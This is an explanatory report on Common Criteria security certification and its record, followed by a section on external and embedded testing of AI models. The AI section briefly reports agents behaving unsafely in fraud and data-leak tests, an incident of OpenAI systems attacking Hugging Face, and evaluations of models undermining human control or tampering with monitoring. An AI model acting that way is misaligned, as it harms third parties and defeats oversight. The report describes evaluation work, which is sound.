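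Under the same amendment, if a product passes reassessment, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body should withdraw the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. A European vendor therefore cannot keep a valid certificate after a failed reassessment by publishing the report, which the 2021 international rules allowed.

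### The standard ages too

Evaluators used version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, with only small revisions, from 2006 until CC:2022 replaced it 16 years later. The changeover is also slow, and version 3.1 will be 21 years old when the last transition date passes at the end of 2027.

The delay arises because the documents depend on one another. Security targets build on profiles, which build on the standard, and a smart card's certificate may depend on the certificate for its chip. When the standard changes, the communities that maintain the profiles have to update them before vendors can follow.

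Smart cards show how long this can take. The main European profile for security chips dates from 2014, and its users could not move smoothly to CC:2022 because the new edition treats formal models of a product's security policy differently. The European Commission therefore adopted a special interpretation for evaluations under that profile starting before 1 October 2026. The Commission's list of recommended profiles, revised in December 2025, still includes a 2009 profile for passports.

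Old requirements can still be good ones. A passport has to do much the same things as it did in 2009, and a stable profile lets a manufacturer reuse its evidence. The guides to attack methods need to change faster, and European evaluators do update them. But an evaluation already under way may continue with the earlier version, because switching halfway through would disrupt the work and delay the certificate. A new certificate can therefore be based on a slightly outdated list of attacks.

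### Evaluations with a fixed budget of days

Some countries tried to reduce cost and delay by limiting the time spent on each evaluation. France introduced the CSPN certificate in 2008, and Germany followed with the BSZ in 2021. In a standard CSPN evaluation, the laboratory has 25 person-days, plus ten if the product uses cryptography. The BSZ sets the time in advance according to the product. EN 17640, a European standard from 2022, describes a common method for such evaluations.

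The vendor writes a short security target and supplies far fewer documents than the Common Criteria require. The evaluators install the product by following its manual, check that the security functions work as described, and spend much of the remaining time trying to break it. When the allotted days run out, they report what they have found. The vendor knows the approximate cost in advance, and the evaluators spend more effort on attacks than on paperwork.

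A difficult flaw may take longer than 25 days to find, and evaluators with little design information will spend some of that time learning how the product works. The result also depends heavily on the skill of the few people doing the evaluation. Such a short evaluation is probably a good choice for a home router or an industrial sensor, but it would be a poor one for a passport chip that criminals can study for months.

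Fixed-time certificates are also recognized less widely. France and Germany accept each other's under their 2022 agreement, but the Common Criteria arrangement does not cover them. A fixed-time certificate applies to a particular version, so it ages as a Common Criteria certificate does, although repeating the evaluation costs much less. Germany requires the vendor to keep supplying security updates while the certificate is valid.

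### The rise in vulnerabilities in 2026

All these remedies assume that flaws arrive slowly enough for people to handle them one by one, but the rate rose sharply in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

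Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has barely changed. But 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. A customer who stays on a certified version for two years now accumulates at least twice as many exploited flaws as before.

Vendors that try to keep their certificates current have a different problem, which is the number of patches. Even at one hour per fix, analyzing the impact of Microsoft's October patches would take an engineer 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks. The fixes cover many products, so no single certificate would need them all. But a certification body could hardly treat several hundred simultaneous changes to an operating system as minor, and a re-evaluation would not be finished before the next month's patches arrived.

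Evaluators also need longer to check public sources for known flaws because they have more results to read. They may have to repeat the search if new flaws appear before the certificate is ready.

The schemes do not appear to have changed their rules in response. The current international rules on assurance continuity date from February 2024 and the European amendment from December 2025, both before most of the increase. Of the existing procedures, Europe's assessed patch management could cope best with monthly updates on this scale, because the laboratory does not have to approve each patch before customers install it. Wider use would change what a certificate means, because buyers would be relying on the laboratory's opinion of how the vendor makes patches and running code that no evaluator had seen.

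## What the record of certified products shows

Governments have issued thousands of Common Criteria certificates since the late 1990s, so it should be possible to check whether certified products have fewer security flaws than others. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic have come closest, by comparing their sec-certs database with the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the American government's catalogue of publicly known flaws. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates in this way.

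### Matching certificates to known flaws

The NVD labels affected products by vendor, name and version, but certificates do not carry these labels. The researchers therefore wrote a program that compares each certificate's title with the labels. The program requires an exact vendor match, the same main version number and a sufficiently similar name. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct and that 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches.

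The program found labels for only 684 certificates, or 13%. Of these, 362 had at least one known vulnerability, which is 53% of the labeled certificates and 7% of all certificates. The true share is probably in between. The lower figure leaves out products that the NVD lists under an unexpected name or not at all. The higher figure is likely inflated because many products seem to get a label only when somebody reports a flaw in them.

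About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified and 41% before. Laboratories did not necessarily overlook the 41%, because the vendor may have already patched the certified version, or the flaw may be in a part of the product outside the evaluation, which the program cannot detect. The most common weakness was the buffer overflow, in which software writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The common weaknesses were much like those in open-source software.

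Smart cards are almost absent from these results. The program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in them, affecting 23 certificates. The researchers left smart cards out of the rest of the analysis because that industry does not report flaws mainly through the NVD. Chips and smart cards make up 32.8% of all certificates, according to sec-certs, and most of the active certificates at EAL4 or above. The statistics therefore cover very few of the products that laboratories examine most closely.

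### Higher levels and less serious flaws

For the remaining products, Janovsky and colleagues tested whether those evaluated more strictly had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products with higher evaluation levels tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. The table gives some of the results.

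| What the level measures | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests (ATE_COV) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Evaluators' own tests (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Tracking of versions (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
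| Fixing of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The assurance level had practically no relation to the number of known flaws, but products with higher levels had somewhat less severe flaws. This is the best statistical evidence for deeper evaluation, but it is modest, because a correlation of −0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

The record also doesn't show that evaluation made flaws milder. Good version tracking, which involves no attacks on the product, was as strongly associated with milder flaws as vulnerability analysis was. Perhaps well-run companies both keep better records and write better code. Product type matters too, since a data diode and a database differ in much more than their assurance levels.

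By contrast, the correlations between flaw fixing and known vulnerabilities are positive. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they did not treat these as findings. A plausible explanation is that a vendor with a good process for handling reports publishes more vulnerabilities than one that ignores them, so the number of known flaws partly reflects the vendor's openness.

### Five failures in certified hardware

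The statistics leave a gap for smart cards, so the table relies on individual cases. The Taiwan case comes from *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* (Bernstein, Chang and colleagues, 2013), the EUCLEAK case from *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), and the others from Janovsky and colleagues.

| Case and year of disclosure | Certified product | Known extent | Time since certification |
|---|---|---|---|
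| Taiwan's citizen cards, 2013 | Renesas chip | 184 broken keys | Unclear |
| ROCA, 2017 | Infineon chips with a particular RSA library | 16 certificates, plus 119 that refer to them | About 5 years |
| Minerva, 2019 | Athena IDProtect smart card | 1 card, plus 32 certificates that may be affected | About 7 years |
| TPM-FAIL, 2019 | STMicroelectronics security chip | 6 certificates | About 1 year |
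| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon chips with its own cryptographic library | About 80 evaluations | Up to 14 years |

Taiwanese citizens use government-issued cards to file taxes and deal with public agencies online. Bernstein and colleagues collected about three million digital certificates from a national directory, including 2.3 million different 1024-bit RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. Recovering the primes is normally impractical, but if two keys share a prime, their greatest common divisor reveals it. For example, the greatest common divisor of 77 and 91 is 7, which gives 77 = 7 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13. The team broke 103 keys this way and another 81 by other methods.

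The cause was a random-number generator that often got stuck repeating a short pattern. According to the team's website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, 46 of the keys contained the same prime, the smallest one above 2^511 + 2^510. The German laboratory T-Systems had tested the chip, and Germany's BSI had certified it at EAL4 with additions.

Random numbers are so basic to a security chip that the flaw was probably inside the certified scope. But the laboratory may have tested cards that worked properly. Only about one key in 12,500 was broken. If the weak keys were spread evenly, a laboratory that generated one key on each of 100 cards would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing a weak key. Evaluating a few samples is a poor way to find a fault that affects only some chips, so each card also needs to check its own random numbers.

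**ROCA.** Infineon's library generated RSA keys in a way that left a recognizable pattern in the public key and made the private key practical to compute. An attacker didn't need the card, so its physical protection made no difference. The chips' certificates named the library, so this flaw was also within the scope. In the survey *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an American laboratory, points out that the evaluators had judged such chips able to resist attackers with High attack potential. They could have questioned the unusual key generation method, but showing that it was dangerous took original cryptographic research.

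**TPM-FAIL and Minerva.** Both flaws affected ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the message, r is a public value derived from k, and N is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

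Even a few bits of k, collected from several signatures, can be enough. If the chip takes slightly longer for some values of k than for others, an attacker with an accurate clock can collect those bits.

TPM-FAIL was a leak of this kind in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects a computer's keys and helps it start securely. It is the clearest of the five cases in which evaluators missed a known type of flaw within the scope of the evaluation, because researchers had known about timing attacks on cryptography since the 1990s and protecting keys is the chip's main purpose.

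The Athena card in the Minerva case used a separately certified cryptographic toolbox from Atmel, which offered both "secure" and "fast" functions. The toolbox's security target stated that the fast functions had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power consumption. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. The toolbox therefore worked as its security target described, but the card's evaluators apparently failed to check that the card used it properly.

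In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found another ECDSA leak, EUCLEAK, in Infineon's library. The library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose running time depends on its input. Infineon hid k by first multiplying it by a random number, but this number was apparently only 32 bits long, so an attacker could search all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values.

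Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. An attacker has to open the device and hold an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes. The equipment costs about €10,000. Roche then needed about 24 hours to compute the key, and he expects that better software could do it in less than an hour.

The vulnerable code was within the scope of the evaluation, and evaluators had access to its source code. But researchers had considered this version of the algorithm safe, and Roche knew of no earlier attack on it. The general danger was familiar because others had already attacked a close variant, and the algorithm's uneven running time first caught Roche's attention. EUCLEAK was partly a new attack, but the uneven running time was a warning sign that evaluators should have followed up.

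It is less certain that the chips would have failed their evaluations if someone had found the attack. On the general points table, an attack that takes an expert three months, with specialized equipment and easy access, scores 21, and the chip fails the strictest vulnerability analysis. If the expert needs more than six months, the attack scores 30 and the chip passes. Roche's project lasted two years, with long breaks. Smart card evaluators use their own table, but they also have to decide how much of that time to count.

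### How one component spreads a flaw

EUCLEAK reports that about 80 evaluations missed the flaw, but the number of independent searches was probably much smaller. Many of the evaluations covered later versions of the same chips, and laboratories can reuse earlier results. The certificates that Roche lists for the oldest chip family make up about half the total, and nearly all of them came from BSI.

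Reuse is normal for smart cards, which often depend on a separately certified chip. The card's evaluators check that it uses the chip as instructed but do not evaluate the chip again. This saves money and lets specialists concentrate on each layer, but a mistake in one layer carries over into every layer above it.

In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped these links by searching each product's documents for other products' certificate numbers. They found 2,712 references among 5,394 products. They then used a program to classify each reference, based on the surrounding sentences, as either a reused component or just an earlier version, with an error rate of about 10%. About 62% of smart cards relied on another certified product, compared with fewer than 3% of products unrelated to smart cards.

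The most widely reused product was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other certified products relied on the chip directly or indirectly. To estimate how far another such flaw might spread, the researchers examined 245 links between products by hand. In 69% of them, the product used the whole component and would probably share any critical flaw in it. They left out the largest group of connected products, which had 707 members, because it was too big to check.

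In November 2023, the ten most influential components were in 23% of all valid smart cards. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, put the figure at 16% in March 2026. These components usually have high assurance levels. Their wide use is a good reason to examine them most closely, but it also gives attackers a reason to concentrate on them.

Because a flaw can spread this way, some certification bodies require old components to be re-evaluated. Germany and the Netherlands, for instance, require this every 18 months for the oldest certificate in such a chain. In the 2024 study, 1% of Dutch smart card certificates appeared to break this rule, compared with 23% of German ones. The German figure may be somewhat too high because certification bodies do not publish every reassessment.

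Estonia's identity cards show why it matters who knows about these links. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian organization sent a notice about ROCA to all EU members. The notice named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon, which had made the chip. Estonia's cards used a different chip with the same faulty library. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections with online voting.

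Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem from the two products in the notice. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but Estonia's was not among them. That certificate appeared only when an expert searched for every chip with that version of the library. Only someone who already understood the flaw could therefore have used the public certificates to warn Estonia.

The NVD has the same weakness. Its entry for EUCLEAK, reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), names Yubico's products and adds only that other uses of an Infineon library may be affected. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that its iShield security keys also had the flaw. A program that relied on the product names in the NVD entry would miss the iShield keys.

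Products that use the same chip do not always share its flaws. German identity cards issued between 2013 and 2020 used chips from the family in which Roche found the EUCLEAK vulnerability. BSI told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that official German documents were safe because they did not use Infineon's library with its chips.

### Evidence that evaluation helps

Evaluators find problems before certification. Patel describes typical cases from network products, such as a security target that lists 12 combinations of encryption algorithms when the device offers only 9. In another case, a device accepts a digital certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken, a flaw that could let an attacker impersonate a trusted server. The prescribed tests are good at catching such errors. Patel adds that the search for known vulnerabilities reliably finds old flaws in third-party software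 if the vendor has disclosed which components it uses.

A discovery does not always improve the product, because the vendor can sometimes change the 12 in the security target to nine instead of fixing the product. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and does not estimate how often each kind of problem occurs.

Certification also seems to make vendors design products more carefully. The 2024 study of references found that some certified products contain safeguards that similar uncertified ones lack. But it also found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of the next certificate instead of fixing the flaw. This can be reasonable when nobody can update the component, but it doesn't make the product's users safer.

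The strongest evidence concerns physical attacks on smart cards and similar chips. Roche's account of EUCLEAK shows how hard these chips are to break. He first looked for a weakness in the main ECDSA calculation and found none. He had to practise on a different card that let him choose the secret key, and he gave up on the project in 2023 before reopening it the following year. In 2021, he and his colleagues published an attack on the NXP chip in Google's Titan security key that needed about ten hours with the device. Roche advises people to keep using vulnerable products rather than switch to ones without a secure chip.

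Ordinary processors seem to offer less protection. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on the main processor of a Fairphone 4 smartphone while it ran complete apps. The researchers overcame interference from the phone's other activity and found that an existing software defence was not enough. They concluded that all smartphones will eventually need certified secure hardware. Nobody has given equally skilled teams the same time to attack both kinds of chip, but the difference is unsurprising, because smart card designers and evaluators have concentrated on physical attacks for decades.

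Physical resistance protects only against attackers who need the card itself. In the Taiwanese and ROCA cases, attackers could work from public keys, and ROCA affected more than a billion devices. Evaluators seem to have been better at preventing attacks on individual cards than at finding mathematical mistakes that weakened many cards at once.

Certification also gives vendors a reason to repair flaws once they become public. After EUCLEAK, BSI certified three Infineon TPM products with corrected software, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. Such fixes often came too late for devices already in use. Yubico had moved to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot update the firmware.

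### What the record cannot show

Researchers prefer to target products that protect something valuable, and many of these are certified. A flaw in a certified chip is also more newsworthy than the same flaw in a cheap gadget. Well-known failures can make the record look worse than it is. Patel, for example, lists the PIN terminal that researchers tapped with a paperclip as a certified product, although no certification body had approved it.

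Certification can also make flaws easier to find. The researchers who attacked the Titan key used public certification reports to identify similar cards to practise on. The Minerva team traced the flaw it found to the Atmel toolbox by reading the card's certification documents. An uncertified card would have had no such documents, and the same flaw in it might still be unknown.

Flaws that vendors fix during an evaluation leave little public evidence because the laboratory's full report is confidential. The reasons for decisions made after certification are often secret too. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 maintenance updates for products with newly disclosed vulnerabilities. In several updates, the vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluated product, but the explanation was left in an unpublished analysis. Another update, issued three years after certification, fixed three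 flaws that were already public when the product was certified.

Early withdrawals are just as hard to interpret. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, only two of which had a known vulnerability. The official portal does not give the reason for a withdrawal, so vendors may have ended the other 41 early for commercial reasons, or there may have been undisclosed flaws.

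The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Companies that pay for certification tend to sell to governments and banks and probably spend more on security anyway, so their products could be safer for that reason. Researchers may also examine these products more closely and so find more flaws in them. The Brno team avoided part of this problem by comparing certified products with one another, but that comparison cannot show what would have happened without certification.

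### A study that could measure the effect

The most convincing test would be a randomized trial. A government could offer to pay for evaluations of products that have never been certified, then pick half of the products at random to evaluate first and make the other vendors wait. Differences between the companies should largely even out across the two groups.

Independent teams would then spend the same amount of time attacking each product, without knowing which ones had been evaluated. They should receive the products as customers normally use them, since testing only the evaluated configuration would miss flaws in functions the evaluation excluded. The researchers would count serious flaws inside and outside the certified scope, and record what evaluators had found and what vendors had changed. This would show whether evaluation improved the whole product or only the part the laboratory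 examined.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose the attackers would find a serious flaw in 40% of the unevaluated products and 25% of the evaluated ones. The study would need about 150 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each attack took 25 person-days, as in the standard French fixed-time evaluation, testing all 300 products would take 7,500 person-days, or about 34 years of work for one person. The 150 evaluations would probably cost even more than this testing.

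Governments are unlikely to spend that much, and smart card vendors, who already need certificates to sell their products, would have little reason to join. As a cheaper first step, certification bodies could publish anonymous totals of the flaws that laboratories find, broken down by severity and by whether the vendor fixed the product, changed the claim or withdrew. These totals would show how often evaluation leads to a repair, though not how secure certified products are compared with others.

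## How AI systems are tested by outsiders and across borders

Nobody could repeat the sec-certs study for AI models, because there is no international register of certified models to compare with known failures. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how the company manages its AI work, not what a particular model does. Governments test models, and outside evaluators examine some of them before release. But no public agreement commits one country to accept another's result in place of its own, and no government body approves the evaluators' work as a certification body would.

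### Governments that test together

The closest equivalent to the Common Criteria's group of governments is a network of public institutes that test AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as a return to long-term priorities in the science of measurement.

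Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held their first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. They ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, with six other participants, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2025).

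The third exercise, published in July 2025, was larger than the first two. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, a founding member of the network, is not among them.

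Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People who spoke each language then checked their judgments.

The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English, and the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The institutes warn that the two exercises covered different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

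The judges' mistakes matter more for anyone hoping to exchange results. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages both were too lenient. If 40 of 100 runs were safe and a judge wrongly passed another 23, the reported pass rate would be 63% instead of 40%. That is the worst case, since some disagreements go the other way, but two countries that used different judges could get very different figures for the same agent.

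Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the second part, on cybersecurity. They agreed on common starting settings for testing two models on two public sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task and the same limit on how much text a model could process. Each team then changed some of the settings. One model became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of those failures may have been due more to the equipment than to the model.

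These exercises are closer to the work of the technical communities that write tests for network devices than to certification. The institutes were mainly studying their own methods, and they published the results under labels such as "Model A", so the results are no use to a buyer. In July 2026 they followed this with a guide to best practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes the accompanying meeting in Seoul as a continuation of that work. The guide could become the basis for prescribed tests, but members have no duty to follow it. The network also has no counterpart to the shadow certifications in which Common Criteria members inspect one another.

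### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a certification scheme. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most parts of the procedure have a counterpart in Common Criteria.

| AI Act | Common Criteria counterpart | Main difference |
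|---|---|---|
| Harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request | Protection profiles and the standard's catalogues | A provider can ignore them, but following them creates a legal presumption that the system complies |
| Notified bodies, which national authorities designate | Laboratories and certification bodies | One organization both examines the system and issues the certificate |
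| Certificates that last up to four or five years | Certificates that usually last five years | A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment |
| Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance | Patch management in the EUCC | Meant for systems that continue to learn after sale |
| Self-assessment | None | Covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk |

The EU AI Act is much weaker as a system of outside testing than it first appears. Among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and a provider that fully applies the harmonized standards can assess even those itself. A company selling software to rank job applicants, for example, checks its own compliance. Where a notified body takes part, the provider normally chooses it, and so has the same incentive to look for a lenient one as a vendor choosing a security laboratory.

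The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed these rules. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI inside products that already need safety approval apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission's main reason was that the harmonized standards would not be ready. Europe had written the law before anyone had agreed on the tests, whereas the governments behind the Common Criteria had evaluated products for more than a decade before they merged their criteria.

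Under Article 42 of the Act, a high-risk AI system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them, once the EU has published a reference to that scheme. The EUCC is such a scheme, so a Common Criteria evaluation could in principle help show that a system complies. But the requirements include protection against poisoned training data and against inputs crafted to make a model fail, which an ordinary security target would not cover.

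Some Common Criteria evaluators already test products that learn from data. An international community has written a module for unlocking phones with a fingerprint or a face, in which the vendor states the highest error rates the product allows and the evaluators check them. This method suits such products because a false match is easy to define and count. ISO/IEC 25959, a planned standard on attack potential for deep learning, would address deliberate attacks, but neither it nor the module covers the general behavior of a chatbot.

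Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a body outside the EU act as a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU. This is narrower than the Common Criteria arrangement, in which member countries recognize each other's certificates. A Japanese body, for example, would apply European rules to products for the European market rather than issue a Japanese certificate for the EU to accept. The EU's testing agreements with countries such as Japan and Australia predate the Act and cover other goods.

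The general-purpose models behind chatbots are covered by separate rules that involve no notified body or certificate. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Testing by the office itself would be closer to the NSA's product testing in the 1980s than to the Common Criteria.

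### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most outside testing of the leading models happens by private agreement. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests covered areas such as deception, laboratory biology and hacking. METR, an American nonprofit, has done such work since 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Like the researchers who bought PIN terminals online, METR could examine those models without asking permission.

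In 2026 evaluators began asking for access to the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a model may do harm while the company is using it internally, before it is sold. Apollo cites an incident that summer in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident began much earlier in development than the stage a final test would have examined. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Common Criteria evaluators get a limited form of this access when they visit development sites, but they go there to judge a product that will be sold.

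On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff work at the company using its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

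Anthropic can, however, remove a great deal from what METR publishes. METR's first report under the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which gives readers more reason to want to see it.

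OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

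Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. The table sets them beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the work | Risk assessments, starting with AI's effect on the pace of research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
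| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | – | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
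| Can the evaluator say that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because the danger from such models was a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges this, saying that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on each request for further access. Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. Buyers get less information than this about disputes between the laboratory and the vendor from a Common Criteria certification report.

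Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

Critics compared these terms with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.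 The lack of standards is real, but it doesn't explain why the access is narrower than Altman promised.

### Who pays and who checks

METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It says donations fund its work, although AI companies provide access to their models and computing credits to run them. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace. These evaluators are more financially independent than a Common Criteria laboratory, which depends on fees from the vendors whose products it examines, but they still rely on AI companies' goodwill for future access.

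Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat pollution reform combined a central fund with random assignment and unannounced rechecks. The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI include neither of the last two safeguards.

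The largest gap in AI testing is the lack of a certification body. Under Common Criteria, that body's reviewers read the laboratory's confidential report, but no equivalent reviewer reads METR's redacted evidence. In the terms of the PIN terminal dispute, the AI models are "evaluated" but not "certified". Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. That committee has an oversight role, but it belongs to the foundation of the company being assessed.

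Evaluators aren't required to be accredited either. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions. This lets readers compare assessments, but unlike accreditation for security laboratories, it doesn't test whether the evaluators are competent.

### Grades of assurance for AI

A reader has no simple way to tell how much more METR could learn at Anthropic than Transluce can in six weeks at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale for this. The paper's lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company, good or bad.

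| Level | Time | What the auditors can see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Also training logs, records of decisions, past incidents and staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
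| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of tests found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-4, the evidence should satisfy even a rival government. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

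They describe AAL-1 as the highest level of practice at the time and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but they thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They call the cost figures loose and very uncertain estimates.

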